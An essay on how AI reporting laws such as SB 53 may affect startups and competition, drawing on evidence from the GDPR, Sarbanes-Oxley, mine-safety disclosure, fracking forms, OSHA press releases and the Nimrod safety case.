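Critics of AI rules often point to the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since May 25, 2018, it has restricted what companies may do with personal data and allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared changes in the number of venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. They used the US as a comparison so that a worldwide slump wouldn't look like an effect of the law. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

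The detailed results fit the claim about startups. Early-stage deals fell by 34%, deals for ventures up to three years old by 30.3%, and deals for businesses that depended heavily on data by about 31%. The effects were largest in the first six months, though some lasted through the next six.

A boom in American venture capital could produce the same gap as a decline in Europe, but the researchers found similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, which makes a US boom a less likely explanation. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, added a comparison between industries that rely heavily on data and industries that don't. In the data-reliant European industries, funding rounds with US investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the other industries. This is decent evidence that some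 investors held back because of the law rather than a bad year in Europe, though it doesn't show a fall in all investment.

The evidence on companies leaving the market is much weaker. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the entry of new ones. App exits averaged about 100,000 a quarter in the year before the law applied, then jumped to 600,000, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022).

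In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns attributed much of the drop to Google, which had begun its first big purge of outdated and poor-quality apps at about the same time. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day about eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's App Store also serves European users, but its number of apps stayed flat that spring and then fell by about a tenth, continuing an earlier decline. Janßen and colleagues had considered whether changes in Google's policies explained the drop and thought the timing ruled them out, but they seem to have missed the purge.

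However, the purge can't explain the results of a survey of 650 German app developers reported by NBER. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Developers may be too ready to blame a law they dislike, but the survey also missed those who had left the business by 2019. It is reasonable to conclude that the GDPR drove out some apps, but many fewer than a third.

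The apps that disappeared had a combined market share of only about 3.3%, so their exit did little to help large companies. Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that nobody launched. It's hard to predict which new products will succeed, and after the law took effect, 40% fewer new apps attracted a large audience.

### Who gains when customers play safe

Large companies can also gain because customers see them as a safer choice. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018, connecting as if from France, and recorded which vendors each site used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

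A week after the GDPR began to apply, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, mostly owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year.

The effect on advertising lasted longer. The working-paper version, *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), reports that sites used 24% fewer advertising vendors after a week and still 6% fewer at the end of 2018. Concentration among those vendors was 25.3% higher at first and 6.3% higher at the end of the year.

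The recovery is hard to interpret. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about them. The number of vendors per site had also been growing for years before the law, and the researchers had no clean comparison group to show how much it would have grown otherwise. They are more confident in the results for the first week.

Exempting small vendors from paperwork wouldn't have stopped websites from dropping them. The same could happen in AI. A hospital choosing between two models may prefer the one whose developer publishes a safety framework and test results, even if the other developer has no legal duty to do so. A small lab could then end up writing a framework even though no law requires it to.

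Reporting duties may help companies attract investors as well as scare them away. Companies exempt from the Sarbanes-Oxley audit check may be able to spend more on research, but several studies that GAO reviewed found that newly listed companies with reduced disclosure duties raised money on worse terms because investors knew less about them. GAO found no clear effect of the exemptions on how many companies go public.

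### How similar are privacy rules and AI rules?

The GDPR covers nearly any business that handles Europeans' personal data, from a two-person app developer to Facebook, while SB 53's full duties cover only a handful of companies. The GDPR also limited what many of those businesses could sell. An app that makes money by tracking its users loses income when it has to ask their permission first, whereas a developer that has to publish a transparency report can still sell its model.

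This makes the 26% fall in deals a poor forecast of how the state frontier laws will affect startup funding. SB 53 barely applies to AI startups, so it gives investors little reason to stop funding them. Some investors might still hold back out of confusion or caution, especially if they can't tell which of several hundred state AI bills will matter to a company.

The GDPR comparison fits other AI rules better. Europe's duties for high-risk uses and Colorado's rules on automated decisions apply to many small companies that sell to ordinary businesses. A startup that ranks job applicants therefore has more reason to worry about the GDPR evidence than one training a frontier model. But even for these companies, providing notices and documents is less of a burden than limits on whether they can use data at all.

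### Staying below the line

Some companies may choose to stay small to keep an exemption. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. Far more firms had 49 employees than had 50. The economists estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the total loss was 3.4% of France's GDP, given how slowly French wages adjust.

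Something similar happened under Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) compared companies whose public shares were worth less than the $75 million threshold with similar companies that had no exemption at stake. The companies below the threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and left fewer shares in outsiders' hands. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would tend to hold down their share prices and keep them below the threshold.

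An AI company would rarely gain by holding its revenue under $500 million. If exceeding that threshold costs $2 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, another $10 million in sales would cover the cost. Only a company that expected its revenue to level off between $500 million and $510 million would be better off staying below the threshold, and a company that doubles its revenue every year would quickly outgrow that range.

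The compute threshold is much easier to avoid, because a developer gives up far less by staying under it than a French firm does by turning away its fiftieth worker. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and would probably lose very little performance. If it had never trained a model above the threshold, it would have no duties under the three state laws. The public would lose more than the developer, because it would get no transparency report or incident reports for a model nearly identical to a covered one.

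### The price of training

For a startup that wants to compete with the leading labs, the cost of developing a model is a bigger problem than compliance. The $140 million in chip rent for 10^26 operations covers one successful training run, but not researchers, data, experiments or failed runs.

Suppose full compliance costs $1 million, roughly what The Future Society estimated for Europe's draft rules. The table compares that with the cost of renting chips now and after a tenfold fall in computing prices. Each percentage is the compliance cost as a share of the total for chip rent and compliance.

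| Training compute | Rent now | Compliance share | Rent after a tenfold fall | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 6.7% | $1.4 million | 42% |
| 10^26 | $140 million | 0.7% | $14 million | 6.7% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 0.07% | $140 million | 0.7% |

At today's prices, a team that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations can also afford to comply with reporting duties. Removing those duties wouldn't make the run affordable for other teams, so they explain very little of why so few companies train frontier models.

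That could change as computing gets cheaper. A European lab that spends $1.4 million on training and $1 million on compliance would have a serious complaint. The states' revenue threshold prevents this, but Europe would probably have to raise its 10^25 threshold to keep the burden from falling on smaller and smaller labs.

### Have any AI companies left or held back?

There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying or withdrawing a model, or relocating, because of SB 53. Relocating would achieve little, since whether the law applies depends on where the model's users are.

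A few AI products have been withdrawn or withheld in Europe, but reporting duties are rarely the main reason. The notice withdrawing two old Stable Diffusion models mentioned the AI Act, along with a wish to tidy up. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 did not give people and companies based in the EU rights to the versions that handle images. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation in 2024, during a dispute over using Europeans' posts as training data, which the GDPR governs. Apple held back AI features that year because of an EU competition law.

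Anthropic recently delayed its next training run by six weeks. No law required the delay, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented as a step in line with rules he wants Congress to pass.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the laws do no harm. New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect, and the European Commission has had the power to fine model providers for only four months. Founders who decide against training a model also rarely announce it. Researchers can't repeat the GDPR studies on the frontier laws because these laws cover too few companies for a statistical comparison. They could count how many new developers train models above 10^25 operations each year, but without reliable compute figures they would be guessing.

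### The regulatory capture dispute

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accused Amodei of this on November 30, 2026. Amodei had just proposed a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside the labs. Under the plan, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

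Sacks wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argued that the plan suits a lab with one family of models but can't work for the many small custom models that businesses are now making.

Sacks also objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations and put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He probably overstated the gap, since Kaplan disclosed a few days later that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would be more likely than the states' threshold to cover Anthropic's own products, so it would be surprising for the company to want it if its aim were to burden others.

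Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits its proposed rules to models above a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026), describes the revenue and spending thresholds as a way to capture "very large developers". A startup with $50 million in revenue that customizes an open-weight model for dentists would be exempt.

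Sacks has a better point about large companies that make many models. If a federal law counted compute the way SB 53 does, the compute used to train a big model would also count toward every customized version of it. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue could then have to produce an assessment for each of 200 versions it had adapted for its customers, while a lab with one model would have to produce only one. Lawmakers could fix this, for example by exempting small modifications.

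Sacks and Anthropic are closer than their language suggests, because much of their disagreement is about which companies the rules should cover. In October, Sacks wrote that some ideas in a draft Anthropic bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. VandeHei and Allen note the other side's worry that small models can be dangerous too, especially downloadable ones.

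They disagree more deeply about whether officials should approve AI models. Sacks would rather rely on product liability to discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability involves no filing costs and doesn't burden startups that cause no harm. But a small company can't pay for a disaster that costs billions, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it deters Google.

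#### Amodei's case and the objections to it

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI's risks depend on how carefully companies build it, and that competition can push them to be careless. Amodei thinks a leading company can also encourage others to adopt better habits. When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those rivals then take an interest in the practice. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

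Amodei wants a law because competitors can choose to ignore an example set by another company. He says Anthropic has tried to limit the collateral damage to small companies, and cites the $500 million revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the legal site Lawfare. Startups dispute that the thresholds protect them, and a16z's complaint about fast-growing companies shows that some expect to cross them soon.

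Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, doesn't think Amodei's sincerity settles much. A company can sincerely believe in a rule that also protects its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

The proposed waiting period would mainly burden the leading labs, because a lab loses most from waiting if its newest model would speed up its own research. A startup that rents someone else's model loses nothing directly. But if every large lab has to wait equally long, the leading company keeps its lead, so the rule's burden on large companies is hard to separate from its advantage to them.

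Safety advocates have accused Anthropic of self-interest for the opposite reason. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim argued that the draft could even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that business interests had won. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

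Both accusations can be right, because a law could require little more of large labs than they already do, prevent stricter rules, and still place some burden on a smaller competitor. For the reporting laws now in force, Hashim's kind of capture is more plausible. These laws require documents that large developers mostly published already, and industry pressure helped remove the audit requirement from New York's law.

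#### What large companies have supported

Most large companies did not welcome reporting laws at first, which suggests that the laws don't favour them. OpenAI, Google and Meta argued against SB 1047 in 2024, and Meta refused to sign Europe's Code of Practice. Anthropic is the main exception. It backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, according to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency.

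Other companies have since moved closer to Anthropic's position. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. VandeHei and Allen report that on the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on superintelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Large companies may support rules more readily once they already follow most of them, or because they have started to worry about their own models, and their public statements are consistent with either explanation.

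The text of the laws is better evidence than anyone's motives. Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million before passing it, and a company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would have preferred the lower figure. The claim that reporting duties favour large companies is stronger for Europe's systemic-risk rules, which have no revenue test, and for any future federal law without one.

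### Foreign open-weight developers

SB 53 can be hard to enforce against a foreign company that publishes its model's weights, even if that company is a serious competitor. The law applies to a Chinese developer whose frontier model Californians can use, and the Attorney General could sue it for failing to publish a framework. But if the company has no offices, bank accounts or paying customers in the United States, California has little to seize, and foreign courts generally don't collect another government's penalties.

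Chinese models are often too small to trigger the reporting duties. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one thirtieth of the state threshold. An American developer that trained the same model would have had no duties under these laws either. Newer Chinese models may be much larger, but their developers don't reliably publish the figures.

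If one does pass 10^26 training operations, the American companies that host it or build on it don't take over its developer's duties. A startup gets a strong model for free, possibly with no safety documents. A large American developer that releases a competing open-weight model must meet all the reporting duties, including the Illinois audit.

That is unfair to the American company, but it probably won't determine which company succeeds. A few million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of training, and China also requires companies that offer generative AI to the public there to complete a security assessment and register with its internet regulator. Those rules focus heavily on political content, so the filings are of little use to Americans judging whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

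Europe has somewhat more power over foreign developers. The Commission can order a company to restrict access to a general-purpose model in the EU or withdraw it from the market. A company that wants European customers has a reason to obey, though a company that gives its weights away and earns its money in China has much less reason to do so.

Rules that slow developers down would affect competition with China more than reporting rules would. If Chinese labs kept going, a delay of 60 to 90 days per model could erase a real part of an American lab's lead. Amodei accepts this and wants to combine domestic limits with export controls on China and talks with the Chinese government about AI safety. The United States and China have already agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law don't make developers wait, so the argument that regulation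 helps China win the AI race applies much more to Amodei's proposal than to existing laws.

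## Has mandatory reporting made other industries safer?

Other industries offer more evidence than AI does on whether mandatory reporting prevents harm. Governments have made companies report accidents and pollution for decades, and economists have compared companies that had to report with companies that didn't. In the best-documented successes, injuries or pollution fell by about a tenth. In other cases, the effect faded or disappeared when other researchers checked it. Sometimes reporting couldn't have an effect because companies ignored the requirement and nobody fined them.

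### How a report could prevent harm

A report improves safety only if someone learns from it and acts, and that person may be the one who writes it. An engineer at Larkspur who has to describe how the company protects its unreleased weights might find that forty contractors can download them. If the engineer has the authority to cut off their access, or can persuade a boss to do it, the report can improve security before anyone else reads it.

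A regulator can respond to a report by sending inspectors, demanding a fix or suing, but only if its staff understand the report and the law lets them act. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports under SB 53 but can't order a developer to change anything.

If a company has to publish something embarrassing, customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell their shares, workers can quit and neighbours can protest. A company that expects this may improve before it has to report. Rival companies may also read a report and fix the same fault in their own products, which they can't do if the state keeps the report confidential.

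The frontier laws combine two older kinds of rule, which *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015) describes separately. Management-based regulation requires a company to study its own hazards and write a plan for dealing with them, such as a safety framework. Information disclosure requires a company to publish facts, as in a transparency report, and relies on others to put pressure on the company.

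Scholars disagree about how disclosure rules change companies' behavior. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, concludes that persuasion and market pressure don't change how companies treat the environment, and that disclosure rules show most promise when they work through the law. Several of the economic studies below found that market or public pressure did matter.

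### Mine records that investors hadn't noticed

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act. The clause requires mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mainly publicly traded companies, to include their serious safety violations in those reports. US companies must also file a notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger.

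Anyone could already look up these violations on the website of the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, so the clause changed only who was likely to see them. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) isolated the effect of this new audience. It took the change in safety at mines belonging to the 151 owners that had to report and subtracted the change at mines whose owners didn't file with the SEC.

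Violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries by 13%. The injuries counted were those that killed someone, caused a permanent disability or kept a worker off the job for at least a week. Mines that had to report averaged 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or about a year's work for 100 people, so a 13% fall is one fewer serious injury a year for about every 530 workers.

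Minor violations, which the companies didn't have to publish, fell too, so inspectors probably weren't just recording serious violations as minor ones. The two groups of mines had also followed similar trends for years before the law.

The improvement came with lower productivity, as coal mined per hour of work fell by 7.1% at the mines that had to report. Since wages were about an eighth of revenue, Christensen and colleagues put the cost at about 0.9% of revenue. The abstract of their paper and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* both give 0.9% as the fall in productivity, which understates the fall almost eightfold.

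The disclosures seem to have mattered mainly because investors read them. Before the law, share prices didn't noticeably move when the agency posted an imminent-danger order on its website. Once companies also had to file a notice, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% over five trading days, though the statistical evidence for that figure is modest. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investing.

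### Fracking wells and their neighbours

Fracking releases oil and gas from deep rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. The wells also bring up large amounts of very salty wastewater, which can spill into streams. Between 2010 and 2015, states began requiring operators to disclose each newly fractured well's location, its owner and the chemicals used, mostly through a public database called FracFocus.

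States adopted the rule at different times, so researchers could compare places that already had it with places that didn't. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, matched 154,324 wells in 16 states to 325,351 water readings taken between 2006 and 2019. They compared levels of four salts common in fracking wastewater in river basins with fracking and nearby basins without it.

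Salt concentrations fell by 9% to 14% after the rules took effect, although the result for bromide, one of the four salts, was generally too uncertain to rely on. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, the version that Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon published in 2023, gives 9% to 17% in its revised abstract. Salt levels usually spike three to six months after drilling begins, when a well produces most wastewater at the surface, and these spikes shrank by 22%. Spills became less common. Operators drilled slightly fewer new wells, but each well produced as much as before.

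Earlier work by the same team had found salt levels well below toxic limits even near the wells, so the study is evidence that operators adopted cleaner practices, but not that fewer people got sick. Its strength is that the outcome data came from water monitoring stations and didn't depend on what operators chose to report.

Operators had to list the chemicals they pumped down, but not what was in the wastewater that came back up, which was the main source of the pollution. Bonetti and colleagues think the forms worked because people could learn from them who was drilling, where and when. Local news coverage, protests and volunteering for anti-fracking groups increased soon after the rules began. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and in counties where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells.

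Counties with a newspaper differ from counties without one in many other ways, so the newspaper comparison is weaker evidence than the overall fall in salt. Still, it fits the mining result. Disclosure can improve behaviour that it doesn't describe if people know whom to blame and have some way to put pressure on them.

Rival operators also read the forms. Bonetti and colleagues cite research by Fetter and others suggesting that operators copied the chemical mixes of more productive wells, which is a way of learning from peers but not of learning to be safer.

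### Bad publicity for unsafe workplaces

Each year, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It didn't make the cutoff public.

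*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) estimates the effect of publicity alone by comparing what happens after fines just above and just below the cutoff for a press release. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first appears in a press release. If nearby workplaces improve more after the larger fine, publicity is the likely reason.

An OSHA press release about one workplace led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, and to fewer injuries. Smaller effects reached as far as 50 kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers had said their clients worried more about the press release than about the fine.

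Johnson calculates that OSHA would have to conduct 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. An earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017), put the number at 40 or more. Both versions give the same 73% estimate, so the larger number depends on how press releases are converted into inspections, and the 73% estimate is safer to rely on.

In the draft, workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions. Johnson argues that workers there had enough bargaining power to demand safer conditions, or higher pay for dangerous work, after reading about a neighbouring workplace. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect of such publicity in future.

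### Effects that faded or failed a second look

Rules that require planning are more like the safety framework than mine records are. In the 1990s, 14 states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such rules and found larger falls in toxic releases where the rules applied.

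Carrigan and Harrington put the reduction in pollution at 30%, but add that the difference had disappeared once the rules had been in force for six years. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements to make. Carrigan and Harrington also warn that some companies treat planning as a formality. Still, a 30% reduction is worth having even if it lasts only a few years. Another study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes can affect toxic releases.

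SB 53 is meant to prevent box-ticking by requiring large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks and review them every year. That may help, but a yearly review can also become routine. In both cases the regulator also sets no target, which is more worrying because a company can stop improving and still comply.

The best-known success in this field is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hygiene scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

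*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the effect of the grades using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, and that illness fell as the outbreak ended. The same test showed the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their restaurant grading.

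Grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but the evidence that they kept people out of hospital has not held up. The original result remains influential, and Bonetti and colleagues still call the 2003 paper "seminal". Nobody published this correction for 16 years, although researchers had thousands of hospital records to work with.

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is harder to judge. It makes factories publish how much of each listed chemical they release, and reported releases fell by 46% in 11 years. As Bonetti and colleagues point out, there are no figures from before reporting began, so nobody knows what the trend would have been without it. Factories also supply the numbers themselves, and they don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a set amount. If a factory's use drops just below that amount, its releases of the chemical can disappear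 from the data even if they hardly change. Bennear (2008) used Massachusetts data in *What do we really know?* to examine how much this distorts conclusions about pollution.

Researchers even disagree about whether the public pays attention to the inventory. Earlier work found that it didn't affect house prices. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018) studied power plants and other polluters that joined the inventory in March 2000 and found that prices of nearby homes fell immediately. Buyers seem to react to new information about a nearby plant, but this doesn't show whether the plant then pollutes less.

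### A duty that nobody enforced

Drug companies and universities have a reason to keep quiet about a clinical trial that went badly, and doctors may then prescribe the drug without knowing that it failed in the trial. A 2007 US law therefore requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public register, usually within a year of finishing. The penalty can exceed $10,000 a day, so a sponsor that is a year late could owe more than $3.6 million.

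DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, but on time for only 41%. Compliance had not improved since mid-2018. DeVito and colleagues blame the poor compliance on regulators' failure to fine anybody.

The odds of complying were also almost 12 times as high for sponsors that ran many trials as for smaller ones, and drug companies complied more often than universities and similar sponsors. A small organisation may have nobody whose job is to post results, but it also had little reason to find someone while missing the deadline brought no penalty.

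The researchers could count the missing reports because the register lists each trial before its results are due. New York's list of large frontier developers will let outsiders check similarly for missing safety frameworks. California has no such list, so outsiders have to work out which companies should have published one. Outsiders can't count the incident reports that developers should have filed but didn't in either state.

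### Paper safety

Reporting can also make an industry less safe if people write reports instead of looking for hazards. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe through gaps in the pipe's insulation, a hazard that had been in the design for decades.

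The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It contained many errors and missed the key dangers.

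Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a belief that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years. People who held that belief treated the safety case as paperwork to finish. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and didn't make that clear to its customer when it handed over the work. QinetiQ signed it off anyway, and people then took the finished safety case as a reason to stop worrying.

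The dangerous pipe was there long before anyone wrote a safety case, so the accident doesn't show that the RAF would have been better off without one. Haddon-Cave criticized the safety case because a careful one would have been the best chance to prevent the accident. He wanted shorter documents, written by the people who operate the aircraft.

The offshore oil industry also relies on safety cases. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring a safety case for each installation, and the regulator has to accept it. Norway uses a similar system of safety plans but does not require them to be approved in advance. The United States made safety management plans mandatory after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, and later added independent audits. These systems are well regarded, but Carrigan and Harrington wrote in 2015 that it was too early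 to measure how well they control the risks of offshore drilling.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, offer a general explanation for failures like the Nimrod's. Safety work is anything an organisation does in the name of safety, such as training sessions, audits, forms and risk assessments. The safety of work is how well the organisation protects people from harm. An organisation can do a lot of safety work without protecting people well, because managers see the work every day but can rarely tell whether it has prevented an accident. Some safety work continues mainly because it reassures customers, regulators or the managers themselves.

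For an AI developer, writing a quarterly risk summary is safety work, while removing forty contractors' access to the model's weights improves the safety of work. A test for dangerous abilities could be either, depending on whether the company would delay a release if the model failed. Rae and Provan's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how much paperwork is useless in any industry, but it explains why more or longer documents are poor evidence that a company has become safer.

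Paperwork can also take senior researchers away from safety work. They may spend time wording a disclosure to avoid legal trouble when they could be testing the model.

### Reports need inspectors

The usual alternative to mandatory reporting is inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California inspected after choosing them at random with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but that the state hadn't chosen.

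Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no sign of lost jobs, lower sales or more business failures. Because the workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, this is the most convincing evidence so far that any of these policies made workers safer.

The 9.4% is close to the 13% fall in mining injuries, but this doesn't show that publishing a report does as much good as sending an inspector, because the mine owners were publishing what inspectors had found. Federal inspectors visit each surface mine at least twice a year and each underground mine at least four times. OSHA's press releases were also about violations that an inspector had seen. These two successes are therefore evidence for publicizing inspections, and much weaker evidence for letting companies describe their own precautions.

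The fracking forms are the best counterexample, because operators filled them in themselves. But the forms listed facts that a neighbour could check by driving past, such as a well's location and owner. An AI safety framework mostly contains judgements, which are harder to check.

Nobody routinely inspects frontier developers under the three state laws. Illinois's auditors will see unredacted documents, but their job is to check compliance. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, which is closer to an inspection if the Commission does this often enough for developers to expect it.

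### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Mandatory reporting worked best where outsiders could measure the harm, compare companies, check what they reported and act on the information. Severe AI risks only partly meet these conditions.

| | Mine records | Fracking forms | OSHA press releases | Severe AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Injuries and violations | Salt in rivers | Violations and serious accidents | Almost none yet, so mostly test results |
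| Comparable data | Same types of violation for every mine | Nearly the same form for every well | Fines above a cutoff | Developers largely choose their own tests |
| Checks and penalties | Frequent inspections; fines and closures | State agencies; water monitoring | Inspections and fines | State lawsuits; Illinois audits from 2028; EU evaluations and fines |
| Readers who can act | Investors | Neighbours, newspapers, environmental groups | Workers, where unions are strong | Regulators, business customers, staff, investors |

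Comparable data is the easiest condition to meet. Two developers can both report a low risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon, but if they used different tests, experts and definitions of "low", a reader can't tell which model is safer. Lawmakers or an industry body could require a few common tests alongside each company's own, though developers might then train their models to do well on the common ones.

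The rules can be enforced in principle, as they could for clinical trials. An attorney general can sue a large developer that publishes no framework, and that case is simple to prove. Proving that a company broke a vaguely worded framework is much harder. Unlike a mine inspector, who can close a dangerous tunnel, a California official who reads an alarming summary has no power to order a shutdown.

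Published safety information may not reach the people who could act on it. Anyone could read the facts on the mine agency's website for a decade, but investors reacted only when the same facts appeared in documents they already used. A long system card on a developer's website may go unnoticed in the same way. If a frontier developer sells shares to the public, a short table of incidents and test results in its SEC filings might reach more people with influence over the developer than the full report does.

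Investors would still worry about too little of the harm. Shareholders can lose no more than they put in, so the share price of a company worth $500 billion can't reflect the full cost of a disaster that does $5 trillion in damage. People who live near a polluting plant drink the water, so their losses aren't capped in this way. But a frontier model has no equivalent group of neighbours. An engineered pandemic would kill people everywhere, and few of them have more reason than the others to read a risk assessment.

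The hardest problem is the lack of measurable harm. The mining law was a response to an explosion, but the researchers measured ordinary injuries, and a drop in those doesn't necessarily mean fewer explosions. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had gone seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work, and managers were on board to congratulate them the day the rig exploded, killing 11 people. An AI developer could likewise reduce rude or inaccurate answers every month without learning anything about whether its model would help with a cyberattack.

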